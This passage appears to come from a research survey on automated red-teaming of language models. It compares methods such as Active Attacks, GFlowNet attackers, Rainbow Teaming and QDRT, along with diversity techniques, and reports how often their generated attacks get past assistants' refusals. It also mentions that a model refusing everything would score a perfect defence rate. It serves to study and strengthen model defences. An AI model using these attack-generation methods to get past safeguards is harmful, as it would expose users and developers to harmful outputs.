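The strongest evidence for Active Attacks comes from using its attacks as training data. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistants to refuse 1,024 prompts from one method, then tested them with prompts from every method. The table gives the average defence rate, which is the share of attacks that did not produce a harmful answer.

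| Source of training prompts | Against all six attack methods | Against GFlowNet | Against Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.6% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| Plain reward | 81.5% | 62.9% | 45.0% |
| Novelty bonus | 82.9% | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 97.9% | 71.9% |
| Active Attacks | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The overall averages of 91.0% and 99.7% make the GFlowNet defence look better than it is, because two of the six attack methods were so weak that even the original assistants resisted about 98% of their prompts. The last two columns are more informative.

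Yun and colleagues highlight the result for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Active Attacks got past the defence trained on GFlowNet attacks 31.28% of the time, while GFlowNet attacks got past the defence trained on Active Attacks only 0.07% of the time. The gap is convincing because it exceeded 23 percentage points for each of the four assistants, with average rates of 28.1% and 0.24%. Their headline ratio of more than 400 means little, since 0.07% is nearly zero and the 31.28% figure varied by about 25 percentage points between runs.

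The cross-test is strong evidence that training on narrow attack sets leaves assistants vulnerable to other kinds of attack, because it counts harmful answers rather than measuring distances between texts. The GFlowNet-trained assistants blocked 97.9% of new GFlowNet attacks, so their training had worked on the kinds of attack it contained. Both methods had used the same number of queries to find the same number of training prompts. If the two sets had only been narrow in different ways, each method's attacks would have succeeded against assistants trained on the other's.

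Nor were the prompts from Active Attacks simply stronger. Against the original assistants they succeeded 89% of the time, less often than GFlowNet's 97%.

Another possible explanation is that the later attackers in Active Attacks got better at defeating refusal training in general because they practised on targets that had already learned to refuse. However, Stable-GFlowNet's attacker trained against a fixed target, and in Kwon and colleagues' cross-test its attacks got past a GFlowNet-trained defence 22.5% of the time, while GFlowNet's attacks got past a Stable-GFlowNet-trained defence 0.03% of the time. Such a gap can therefore arise without practice against hardened targets. Their main comparison did not include Active Attacks, so it does not show which of the two methods finds more.

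A larger concern is that an assistant could get a perfect defence rate by refusing everything. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored about the same on six general benchmarks before and after training on Active Attacks, but those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they probably wouldn't reveal excessive refusal. A model trained to refuse questions about tetanus treatment could be less useful to people with ordinary medical questions.

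The prompts collected by attacking the 1.5-billion-parameter assistant also protected larger models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a defence rate of 99.3% after training on the Active Attacks prompts and 70.5% after training on the GFlowNet prompts. The choice of prompts made little difference for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had a rate above 99% with either set.

### Base models also narrow under reward

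The attacker in these experiments seems to have been a base model, since Yun and colleagues call it pretrained and name it Qwen2.5-1.5B, without the "Instruct" in the assistant version's name. The published examples of its attacks after plain reward training were near-copies of one question about computer networks.

That model may already have been fine-tuned, however. Kwon and colleagues, who say they followed the same task set-up, first fine-tuned it on two collections of harmful prompts. Hong and colleagues' GPT-2 attacker is a clearer case. They started from the pretrained model, and plain reward training still produced repetitive attacks. Given this result and the earlier Gopher results, starting from a base model is unlikely to be enough to prevent acquired narrowing.

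### A diversity term with mixed results

Variety should be especially useful when an attacker faces goals it has not trained on. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, NVIDIA researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary assistant, to attack from written descriptions of goals, then tested it on new goals. When training did not reward variety, the checkpoint that did best in validation succeeded on about 29% of these attacks, compared with 21% before training, but its successful attacks were slightly less varied.

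The researchers then added a reward for being unlike a fixed set of attacks that the model had written before training. The result depended on the set-up:

- **With Qwen3-8B as the target and one pass through the training data,** success fell slightly on the training goals but rose on unseen ones. Successful attacks became more varied than those of the untrained model.
- **With Gemma-3-12B as the target and three passes,** training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded, although this set-up had given the best results without the diversity term.

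The cause of the collapse is unknown. The researchers gave success and diversity equal weight and lacked the computing power to try other weights. They report the reward for a successful attack in the second set-up as 1.0 in one place and 0.2 in another. If it was 0.2, a failed attack far from the reference set could have earned more than a successful one close to it. But the run that improved also used 0.2, so the low reward cannot fully explain the collapse.

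Another weakness is that the reference set is fixed. It rewards the attacker for moving away from its old attacks, but not for making the new ones differ from one another, so an attacker could move all its attacks to one new area and still get the full bonus. Zhao and colleagues' nearest-neighbour reward avoids this because every new attack is added to the history.

### Novelty without new failures

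An attacker can also earn a diversity reward through changes that expose nothing new. The NVIDIA researchers read attacks produced with the diversity term and could not identify any additional features. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so their reward includes brevity. They also report that the novelty-bonus attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their scores.

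The problem is harder to spot when researchers use similar measures for training and evaluation. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains an attacker in two stages. The first rewards only novelty in wording and meaning, and a separate model then paraphrases the prompts to vary them further. The second rewards toxic answers but still gives some reward for novelty. Lee and Lee combine diversity D and toxicity T in a harmonic mean, 2DT/(D + T), which is low if either is low.

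ToxiPrompt scored 0.779, compared with 0.680 for the next-best attacker, CALM. But D in this comparison is one minus Self-BLEU, which measures only variety of wording and is part of what the first stage rewards. With CALM's wording diversity, ToxiPrompt would have scored about 0.705, so roughly three-quarters of its lead comes from more varied wording. Its toxicity score was also higher, at 0.651 compared with 0.610, but neither wording diversity nor toxicity shows whether it found more kinds of failure.

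Results for older methods also vary greatly between studies. The novelty bonus did well in Hong and colleagues' tests and reasonably well in Zhao and colleagues'. In Kwon and colleagues' tests it produced only four distinct successful attacks out of 1,024, compared with three for plain reward training, and in Lee and Lee's it had the lowest toxicity of the five methods. In Beutel and colleagues' three runs, its success rate averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 42 points. The bonus may be sensitive to its settings, and researchers proposing a new method may tune older ones less carefully. Most of these studies find that plain reward training leaves very few distinct attacks, and that finding is therefore more reliable than a new method's margin over its rivals.

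A cross-test would be a better way to compare ToxiPrompt with CALM. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a target model to resist each method's attacks, then attack each copy with the other method's prompts. If ToxiPrompt's extra variety is only in the wording, its attacks should rarely succeed against the copy trained on CALM's.

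## Searching category by category

A novelty reward based on wording or embeddings gives an attacker credit for any change in either, even one that exposes no new weakness. Quality-diversity search instead starts with a list of the kinds of attack people want to find and looks for the best example of each.

### How the search fills a grid

The most common version, MAP-Elites, comes from evolutionary computation. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought it to red teaming. The basic algorithm has six steps:

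1. Choose the features that should vary, such as the type of harm and the style of attack. Each feature is an axis.
2. Divide each axis into categories. Every combination of categories is a cell in a grid, called the archive.
3. Put some starting examples in the archive.
4. Pick a stored example at random, change it, and score the result.
5. Find the cell where the new example belongs. Store it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the example already there, and otherwise discard it.
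6. Return to step 4.

Suppose a small archive has two risk categories and three styles, and a judge scores each attack from 0 to 1. The search begins with four attacks:

| | Role play | Slang | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.6 | empty | 0.3 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.4 | empty |

In the first round, the search takes the fraud attack written as role play and rewrites it in slang. The new attack scores 0.5 and fills the empty cell. In the second round, it takes the privacy attack written in slang and rewrites it as role play. The result scores 0.1, so the old attack at 0.2 stays. In the third round, it takes the new fraud attack in slang and changes the subject to privacy. This version scores 0.7 and replaces the privacy attack in slang that scored 0.4.

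| | Role play | Slang | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.7 | empty |

Coverage, the share of cells with an attack in them, has risen from 67% to 83%. The sum of the scores, known as the QD-score, has risen from 1.5 to 2.3. A search for the single best attack would already have dropped the attack that scored 0.2, but here it stays until a better one appears in its own cell. The third round also shows how an attack in one cell can lead to a better attack in another.

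### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues crossed ten risk categories with ten attack styles to make a grid of 100 cells. In each round, their system chose a cell to fill, favouring those whose current attacks were weak. The mutator, an instruction-tuned Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, then rewrote a stored attack to fit that cell. A second copy of the model acted as the judge and compared the target's answers to the new attack and to the cell's current one. The system kept whichever attack drew the more harmful answer.

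After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attacks in the archive worked against two small Llama assistants, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The full archive is weaker evidence of variety than it looks, because any sufficiently reworded attack could fill an empty cell, and the system labelled each attack with the style it had requested without checking that the mutator had used it. The risk categories are more reliable, because a separate classifier, Llama Guard, counted an attack as successful only if the answer violated the intended category. By that measure, 95% of the attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded.

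Samvelyan and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Attacks succeeded less often when the mutator wrote every attack from scratch or rewrote attacks only within their own cells. In a related test, the system looked for trivia questions that a small model would get wrong, using topic, question word and length as axes. It filled 97% of the cells when it built on earlier questions and 90% when it did not. Most of the empty cells were for short questions.

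One test removed a filter that rejects a rewritten attack if it shares too much wording with the original. The filter normally discards about 24% of rewrites. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording among the attacks, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Because the categories overlap, one strong attack can fill many cells of the archive with only small changes, so a full archive can still contain little variety. The filter is only a partial remedy because it compares each attack only with the one it was rewritten from and doesn't detect paraphrases.

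There is some evidence that the grid adds variety the mutator would not produce by itself. Samvelyan and colleagues gave the same mutator to PAIR, an earlier method that repeatedly revises attacks on one goal. On a benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours, PAIR's attacks had a Self-BLEU of 0.74 and Rainbow Teaming's had 0.51, though PAIR's set was twice as large, which tends to raise the score. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 behaviours and PAIR on 11 according to Llama Guard, but on only 7 and 1 according to the benchmark's own classifier.

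### Training on the archive

To see whether the attacks were useful as training data, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B. They fine-tuned the model to refuse the 1,200 attacks from 12 of the runs and tested it on the 300 attacks from the other three. The success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model's scores for mathematics and general knowledge changed little.

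They then ran a new search against the fine-tuned model, and 39% of the attacks in the final archive worked. The training data had included about 12 attacks for each cell, so it covered every category, but evidently not everything that works within a category. The 300 test attacks were easier to resist because they came from a search against the original model, whereas the new search could adapt to the fine-tuned one.

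### Several specialised attackers

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT), Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained four copies of GPT-2 as attackers on a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. Each attacker specialised in some of the styles. Every 400 training steps, the system reassigned the styles, giving each attacker those it wrote most often.

At each step, an attacker receives a cell and writes an attack for it. The reward is

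P(category) × P(style) × P(harmful)

where judge models estimate the probability that the answer falls in the requested risk category, that the attack has the requested style, and that the answer is harmful. An attack that works but uses the wrong style therefore earns little. The training algorithm is a GFlowNet.

Wang and colleagues sort finished attacks into cells by the judges' labels, not by what the attacker was asked to write. They count a cell as covered even if its best attack fails. The next table shows coverage and then the average harmfulness score of the best attacks in covered cells (the QD-score divided by the number of covered cells). Ruby Teaming extends Rainbow Teaming with a memory of earlier attacks.

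| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 0.52 | 66%, 0.52 | 46%, 0.85 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58%, 0.51 | 82%, 0.59 | 54%, 0.78 |
| Plain reward | 58%, 0.72 | 58%, 0.72 | 68%, 0.78 |
| GFlowNet | 74%, 0.70 | 75%, 0.67 | 80%, 0.82 |
| QDRT | 96%, 0.69 | 98%, 0.62 | 98%, 0.86 |

QDRT's advantage over the other trained attackers comes from filling more cells. Its best attack in a typical cell was about as harmful as theirs, and slightly less harmful against two of the three targets.

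The comparison favours QDRT, because it trained on the grid that the researchers used for scoring, while the plain-reward and GFlowNet attackers trained without it. Naming the cell seems to account for much of the gain. When Wang and colleagues only fine-tuned GPT-2 to write attacks for a named cell, without reward training, it covered 75% to 83% of the grid. On each target, this was at least as much as the fully trained GFlowNet covered.

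To check that the result did not depend on one judge, Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles. QDRT's QD-score fell by 2% to 10% but remained the highest on all three targets. However, the second judge used the same 11 styles, and Wang and colleagues left the effect of a different list to future work.

### Combining tactics that people wrote

Variety can also come from people. WildTeaming, an earlier system, drew on 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 attack tactics collected online. It combined them at random and asked a model to write an attack from each combination. This method explores widely but doesn't use successful attacks to guide later ones.

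*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random choice with a learned one. There are about 670 million possible pairs of request and tactic, far too many for a grid, so each attempt considers only 500 random pairs. A small neural network predicts how well each pair will work and how uncertain that prediction is. The method then draws a score for each pair from the resulting range and picks the pair with the highest score, so an uncertain pair sometimes beats one with a better prediction. The attacker, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, writes an attack from the chosen pair, Llama Guard judges the target's answer, and the network learns from the result.

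One setting controls how much weight the system gives to uncertainty. The next table compares random choice with an exploratory and an aggressive version of the system, each with 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B.

| | Random | Exploratory | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity between attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

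The aggressive version had five times as many successes as random choice but used only 22% more requests. The exploratory version used 53% more requests, and its attacks were hardly more alike than the random ones.

Many of the 50,500 requests are probably close variants rather than distinct failures, so Zymet and colleagues also grouped the exploratory version's successes by meaning. They found 14 clusters of requests and nine families of tactics. They tested the aggressive version against Llama-3-70B on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and it succeeded on 93.4% of them with up to 150 attempts at each. The published figure for Rainbow Teaming is 24.4%, but this comparison measures success rate and not variety.

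Because people wrote the tactics, the system depends less on what the attacker model would produce by default, but that model still writes the final text. The exploratory version's successful attacks had an average similarity of 0.265, compared with 0.152 for the requests behind them. The model may have removed some of the differences between the requests, although the added tactics and greater length could also make the attacks look more alike.

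### When the grid has too many cells

Testers of ordinary applications often want many more than two axes. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* describes STELLAR-D and tests it on chatbots, navigation assistants and voice-style control of car functions. The navigation tests had 13 features, such as the type of place, how polite the request was and whether it contained filler words. These features allow about 11.7 million combinations, and the car-control tests allow nearly 1.9 billion.

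STELLAR-D keeps the features but does not try to fill every cell. It recombines and changes lists of feature values, and a language model turns each list into a request. The search favours requests that make the application fail and whose embeddings are far from those of failures already in its archive. Each round, it replaces some of the weakest tests with new random ones. A "greedy" version draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one furthest from the archive.

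*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* counts kinds of failure by pooling the failures from every method and clustering them by the meaning of the request and the answer. It then draws an equal number of failures from each method and measures the share of clusters each sample covers. The first column of figures below is for one navigation assistant running on GPT-5, and the second is an average over all the applications.

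| Search | Failures found | Clusters reached |
|---|---|---|
| Failure only | 209 | 72% |
| STELLAR-D | 128 | 77% |
| STELLAR-D, greedy | 116 | 78% |
| Random | 56 | 78% |

Searching only for failures found the most failures, but they were concentrated in fewer clusters. Random testing was as varied as the greedy version of STELLAR-D, and on harmful requests it was more varied than either version. But STELLAR-D usually found many more failures than random testing, with similar variety.

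Equal samples make the comparison fair in one respect, but they don't show how many clusters each method reaches in total. A method that finds 209 failures could reach more clusters than one that finds 116, even if each of its failures adds less. A developer who can read every failure would care about that total.

Several clusters can also contain the same kind of failure. A BMW expert reviewed clustered failures from one car-control prototype and merged related clusters until six types remained, such as ignoring part of a request or confirming a change that had not happened. A failure in another cluster may therefore be another example of a known fault.

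### Failures outside the axes

People choose the axes in all these systems, and nothing directs the search toward a failure that no category describes. Samvelyan and colleagues list fixed axes as a limitation of their method. *T-MAP* (2026) extends the approach to agents that use tools, but its grid still consists of risk categories and attack styles.

A different pair of axes can expose different gaps. *CART* (2026) arranges tests in a grid by risk category and by the capability each test exercises. Prompt injection, for example, can test how a model follows instructions, controls its tools or handles several languages. An archive that covers every combination of risk and style could still contain tests of only one of these capabilities. A grid at least makes the empty cells visible, which an unstructured collection of attacks does not.

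Well-known categories may also become less useful with time. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practice, reports that defence teams often strengthen systems in advance against the risks in a published taxonomy, so attacks from those categories find fewer weaknesses. A high score on a familiar set of categories may mainly show that the developers already knew them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more broadly that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low.

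### Axes from models and data

A model could propose the axes. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) suggested this for creative writing and tested one part of it by adding a second axis halfway through a 2,000-step search. The results were promising, but the test mainly showed whether a search can handle a new axis, not whether a model can propose a good one.

That second problem seems harder. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) found that it is easy to get axes that seem relevant from a language model, but difficult to infer axes that lead to useful variety. An assistant that defaults to a narrow range of answers might also propose the axes everyone already uses.

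Axes can also be learned from data. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, learned them from the raw sensor readings of simulated robots, and on three tasks the search did about as well as with hand-written axes. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, derived axes from the situations an agent encounters and the actions it takes. Both results are encouraging, but the meaning of an attack is harder to measure than a robot's movements.

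Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tried red teaming with no preset axes. Their search groups similar attacks as it runs and uses the groups to choose which attacks to rewrite. They measured similarity in two ways, by comparing embeddings and by whether a model classifies two texts as implying each other. They paired each measure with two grouping methods and ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 attacks per run.

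Two of the combinations tied for the best median score among their top 50 attacks. One used embeddings and typically ended with 55 groups, while the other used implication and ended with two. Among the highest-scoring attacks, the embedding version had 21 groups covering 20 topics. The implication version had 70 ungrouped attacks on seven topics, and nearly half of them came from a single starting attack. Grouping by embeddings thus preserved a wide range of topics without anyone listing them, although the starting attacks came from existing collections of harmful requests.

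Searching category by category did not preserve variety among the best attacks. The average distance between the top 50 attacks fell during the search in every combination, and neither grouping method consistently slowed the fall. Shelar and Desell conclude that the number of groups is not a reliable measure of diversity.

### Similar attacks within a cell

The models that write the variations are usually post-trained assistants, as in Rainbow Teaming, Adaptive Instruction Composition, and Shelar and Desell's system. A grid counteracts one effect of their reduced diversity by making them write for categories they might never choose unprompted. It does much less to vary how they write within a category. If an assistant tends to write role-play attacks in one way, it may write versions of the same story for ten different risk categories.

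QDRT's attackers are less exposed to this problem because GPT-2 is a base model. But Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on attacks that PAIR had expanded with another language model, so some of that model's tendencies may have carried over.

QDRT's training also does little to encourage variety within a cell. It stores several attacks per cell for reuse, and when a cell is full, a more harmful attack replaces the least harmful one. Earlier GFlowNet attackers checked that a stored attack differed from the others, but QDRT dropped that check because distance in wording or embeddings does not guarantee a different kind of attack. Without a check, though, a cell can fill with near-copies. Coverage and the QD-score would not reveal this, since both depend only on the best attack in each cell.

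Shelar and Desell measured variety within groups. In the version with 55 groups, the average embedding distance was about 0.18 between attacks in the same group and 0.83 between the leading attacks of different groups. Part of that gap exists because the method groups similar attacks together. The same measurement would be more informative for a grid of named categories, which doesn't group attacks by similarity. A low distance within cells would show that the search had found one way of attacking in each category and repeated it.

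Developers can also increase variety within cells during the search. *RainbowPlus* (2025) generates a batch of candidates in each round and filters them for diversity before it updates the archive. The filter can only select from what the mutator generates, so a more varied mutator might help more. One way to run the missing comparison between base and aligned attackers would be to change only the mutator in Rainbow Teaming.

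## Sampling from base models and prompting for variety

A search grid does little to change an assistant's habits within each category. Some methods for restoring variety prompt the finished assistant differently, while others sample from the base model. Anyone can change a prompt, but few people outside a company can use the base version of its leading model.

### Raising the temperature

A model picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

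Raising the sampling temperature could in principle undo the typicality effect. In the earlier example, post-training cubed and renormalized the probabilities of three equally good answers, which changed them from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. A temperature of 3, applied to whole answers, would restore the original probabilities.

Temperature acts on single tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 99.9% and another 0.1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the second token's probability rises to about 1%. That helps if the rare token leads to an unusual idea. But if a nonsensical word gets the same boost at every point in a 200-word text, the chance that the text contains no nonsense falls from 82% to about 14%.

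The measured effects of raising the sampling temperature are mostly weak. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found that 300 separate requests to name one travel destination produced only two different answers, and that results varied very little at both temperatures tested, 0.2 and 1.0. Springer and colleagues found that higher temperatures made an ordinary assistant's stories worse and, beyond a certain point, did not make them more varied.

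In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write training questions at several temperatures, and the more varied questions were not reliably more useful for training. When the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.0, the mean similarity of the coding questions fell from 0.45 to 0.37, but the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on them also fell, from 22.9% to 20.1%. For questions about Wikipedia passages, similarity hardly changed, yet accuracy rose from 42% to 49%, though the test had only 100 questions.

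*Beyond Surface Alignment* offers a likely reason for temperature's weak effect. Alignment concentrates probability most sharply at the first tokens of an answer, which often determine its approach. When a model writes out its reasoning, probability also becomes concentrated at later tokens and the output becomes less sensitive to sampling settings, so temperature may help even less with reasoning models.

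### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality explanation, also designed a prompt called Verbalized Sampling to get more varied answers. It asks for several answers at once, usually five, each with its probability, with instructions to sample at random either from the full range of answers or only from those with a probability below 0.10.

They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. For "tell me a joke", that is one particular joke, but for a request for a distribution, it is a varied set. In one check, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for US states, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus.

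The next table compares results for four prompts, averaged over many models. The first three numeric columns give mean embedding distance as a percentage. The last column gives the share of known correct answers that appeared in 100 responses to questions such as "Name a US state".

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Correct answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 10% |
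| A list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 64% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 67% |
| The same, after written reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 | 68% |

Zhang and colleagues report that asking a model for a list of answers with their probabilities makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for a single answer. Asking for a list without probabilities already provides 59% to 95% of the gain in the table, depending on the task. Adding the probabilities increases diversity further on every task, but usually by much less than the list does.

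Their most direct evidence on inherited narrowing comes from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints. After preference optimization, ordinary prompting produced poems with 23.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 66.8% for Verbalized Sampling. Much of the lost variety was therefore still in the model's weights. Larger models also gained more from the method, which is encouraging because larger assistants tend to produce less varied output by default.

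Zhang and colleagues also used the method to write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, then fine-tuned small models on them. Average accuracy was 32.8% before training. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions written one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions written as a list, 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling, and 37.5% with a version of Verbalized Sampling that asks for more batches in the same conversation.

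One experiment with Verbalized Sampling resembles writing test cases. GPT-4.1 had to write ten convincing but wrong solutions to each of 50 school mathematics problems. When it wrote them one at a time, only 34% were wrong, and 18% of all its responses were wrong in a new way. With Verbalized Sampling, these figures rose to 74% and 50%. Most of the increase in new wrong solutions came from GPT-4.1 following the odd instruction more often, since the share of wrong solutions that were new rose only from about 53% to 68%.

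Zhang and colleagues report that the method does not make models less safe. If that holds generally, the method probably won't help a red team get past refusals.

### Later tests of the method

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request to generate all possible answers. When models could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.4% of the correct answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89.3% with Llama and 77.6% with GPT-4o. Adding probabilities to the plain request raised Llama's coverage slightly, to 93.8%, but reduced GPT-4o's to 87.2%.

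Other studies confirm the large advantage over single answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, one request for a distribution produced 34 or 35 destinations, while 300 single requests produced two. These results suggest that a tester should first ask for a long list and treat the probabilities as optional. However, Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality falls when the model must write too many answers in one response.

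### Drafting with a base model

Zhu and colleagues' method, BARE (Base-Refine), has two stages. First, a base model continues a document containing three examples by writing a new one. An instruction-tuned model then edits each draft separately, prompted to correct errors and improve the style but keep the theme.

In the first comparison, Llama-3.1-70B and its assistant version each wrote 500 posts for a collection of 20 online newsgroups, choosing the newsgroup for each post. The base model covered 19 of the 20 topics, and the assistant covered 14. The next table shows the mean cosine similarity between items, where a lower figure means more variety. The last column gives the similarity for the drafts after the assistant refined them.

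| Task | Assistant | Base model | BARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.406 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.246 | 0.162 | 0.134 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.421 | 0.313 | 0.305 |
| Coding questions | 0.389 | 0.477 | 0.481 |

The base model's outputs were more varied on three of the four tasks, even though it ran at a lower temperature. Its outputs were less varied on coding questions because it copied phrases from the examples in its prompt.

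Refinement preserved the variety of the mathematics problems, but it moved the emails' similarity more than halfway back towards the assistant's level. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that refinement preserves the drafts' variety is therefore right for the mathematics problems but not for these emails. With GPT-4o as the refiner, the emails' similarity was only 0.356, so the loss of variety depends on which model does the editing.

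They also argue that prompts for variety cannot replace a base model, and most of the prompts they tried on GPT-4o had weak effects. For mathematics problems, similarity was 0.427 with ordinary prompting. Showing the model its earlier problems and asking for a different one reduced it only to 0.398, and changing the examples at random raised it to 0.463. Personas lowered it to 0.308, but mostly by changing incidental details.

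Asking for several items in one response worked much better than their conclusion implies. It cut the similarity among GPT-4o's emails from 0.574 to 0.363, almost as low as the Llama base model's 0.350, and the similarity among its mathematics problems to 0.347. This agrees with the evidence that most of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling comes from lists.

### How much the base drafts contribute

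To test whether the extra variety was useful, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter assistant on 1,000 mathematics problems from each source. Before this training, the assistant answered 21.8% of 500 real problems correctly.

| Writer of the drafts | No refinement | Refined by Llama assistant | Refined by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama assistant | 17.8% or 22.4% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
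| Llama base model | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |

The first cell has two values because two tables in *BARE* disagree. The reported 101% improvement compares 35.8% with the lower value, and it combines the effects of base drafts, refinement and a stronger refiner. With the same refiner, base drafts added 4.4 or 5.0 percentage points. A gap of that size on 500 problems could partly be due to chance, but it appeared with both refiners.

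Results on other tasks were uneven. A classifier trained on newsgroup posts reached 49% accuracy with BARE's posts, 30% with the assistant's and 29% with unrefined base drafts, so the wide range of topics helped only after refinement. On coding questions, the 8-billion-parameter version of BARE beat the assistant's data, 28.1% to 20.6%, but the 70-billion-parameter version was slightly behind, 25.6% to 26.0%.

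### Switching models during generation

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, combine the base and aligned models within each answer. They started from the gap between the two versions of Llama-3-8B, which differ 3.15-fold in diversity (8.13 versus 2.58 distinct answers out of ten) and 5.95-fold in quality. The quality ratio is only a rough guide because reward scores have no natural zero.

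Their best-performing rule chooses a model for each step of the text:

1. If the assistant's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the assistant writes it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model gives its own favourite token a probability below a set threshold, the base model writes the next token.
3. In all other cases, the assistant writes.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the request is for a holiday destination. After "Visit", the base model might give the most likely place a probability of only 0.15, so the base model chooses the next word. If it chooses "Grand", it might then give "Canyon" a probability of 0.95, so the assistant takes over. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text. The models switch only between words, so neither has to finish a word the other began.

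Wang and colleagues plotted variety against quality at many settings and measured the area under the curve. Their method scored 0.403, compared with 0.261 for the best earlier method and 0.186 for the assistant alone. On one benchmark, choosing the model at random scored 0.451, close to their method's 0.474, so simply mixing the models seems to produce much of the gain. The rule for choosing the model mattered more for variety in meaning than in wording.

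Combining two assistants under the same rule scored only 0.014, perhaps partly because changing the threshold has little effect when the two models are similar. But human judges also found the base–assistant mixture more varied than the assistant alone, in 79% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 64% on another.

The improvement still leaves a lot of repetition. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 15% of the mixture's output had a similarity below 0.6, which Wang and colleagues consider truly diverse. The best sampling method for the assistant alone reached 8% at the same quality. High thresholds also caused some answers to stop too early, though a program can detect these by their length and restart them.

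*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of an assistant's layers to their base-model weights. This increased variety in three model families even when the prompt already used Verbalized Sampling, so changing the weights can add to the variety gained from prompting.

### Preserving variety through post-training

A developer that controls the whole training process can try to prevent the loss of diversity. Springer and colleagues tried this by pretraining models to write short tags for features such as topic, location and characters before writing the text itself. The sample answers used in fine-tuning have tags too, so fine-tuning can teach the model how to answer once it has a topic, without also teaching it the narrow mix of topics in those answers.

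The model that closed about 85% of the gap in story variety was about as accurate on nine general tests as an ordinary fine-tuned model (62.3% compared with 62.4%).

The tags were needed both in pretraining and when the model wrote. When the same model answered without them, the entropy of its stories fell from 8.30 to 7.01, close to the ordinary model's 6.88. In a 1-billion-parameter model, adding tags only during fine-tuning raised entropy from 6.64 to 7.06, while the full method reached 7.67. A developer therefore cannot get the full benefit by fine-tuning an existing base model with tags.

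Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned models on stories limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. The ordinary models became narrower as the list shrank, while the tagged models changed much less. Springer and colleagues suggest that tags for mathematics could name a proof strategy. Tags for a research question or a method of attack might work the same way, but the experiments covered only stories and chat.

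### Base models as attackers

*ASTPrompter* tested an untuned base model as an attacker. Llama-3.1-8B continued ordinary Reddit conversations with a second copy of itself, and 2.6% of the second copy's replies were unsafe. A collection of human-written attacks had a similar rate of 3.0%, while the same model reached 39.0% after attack training. The untuned Gopher attacker of Perez and colleagues drew offensive replies at a similarly low rate of 3.7%.

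The untuned Llama was only continuing a conversation, so these rates do not show that a base model is bad at attacking on request. Its text was the most natural of all the methods, measured by how probable the text was under the target model. Such an attacker is probably better suited to finding faults that ordinary users might meet than to imitating a determined opponent. *ASTPrompter* did not measure variety. Its target was another base model, so the result may not carry over to assistants with safety training.

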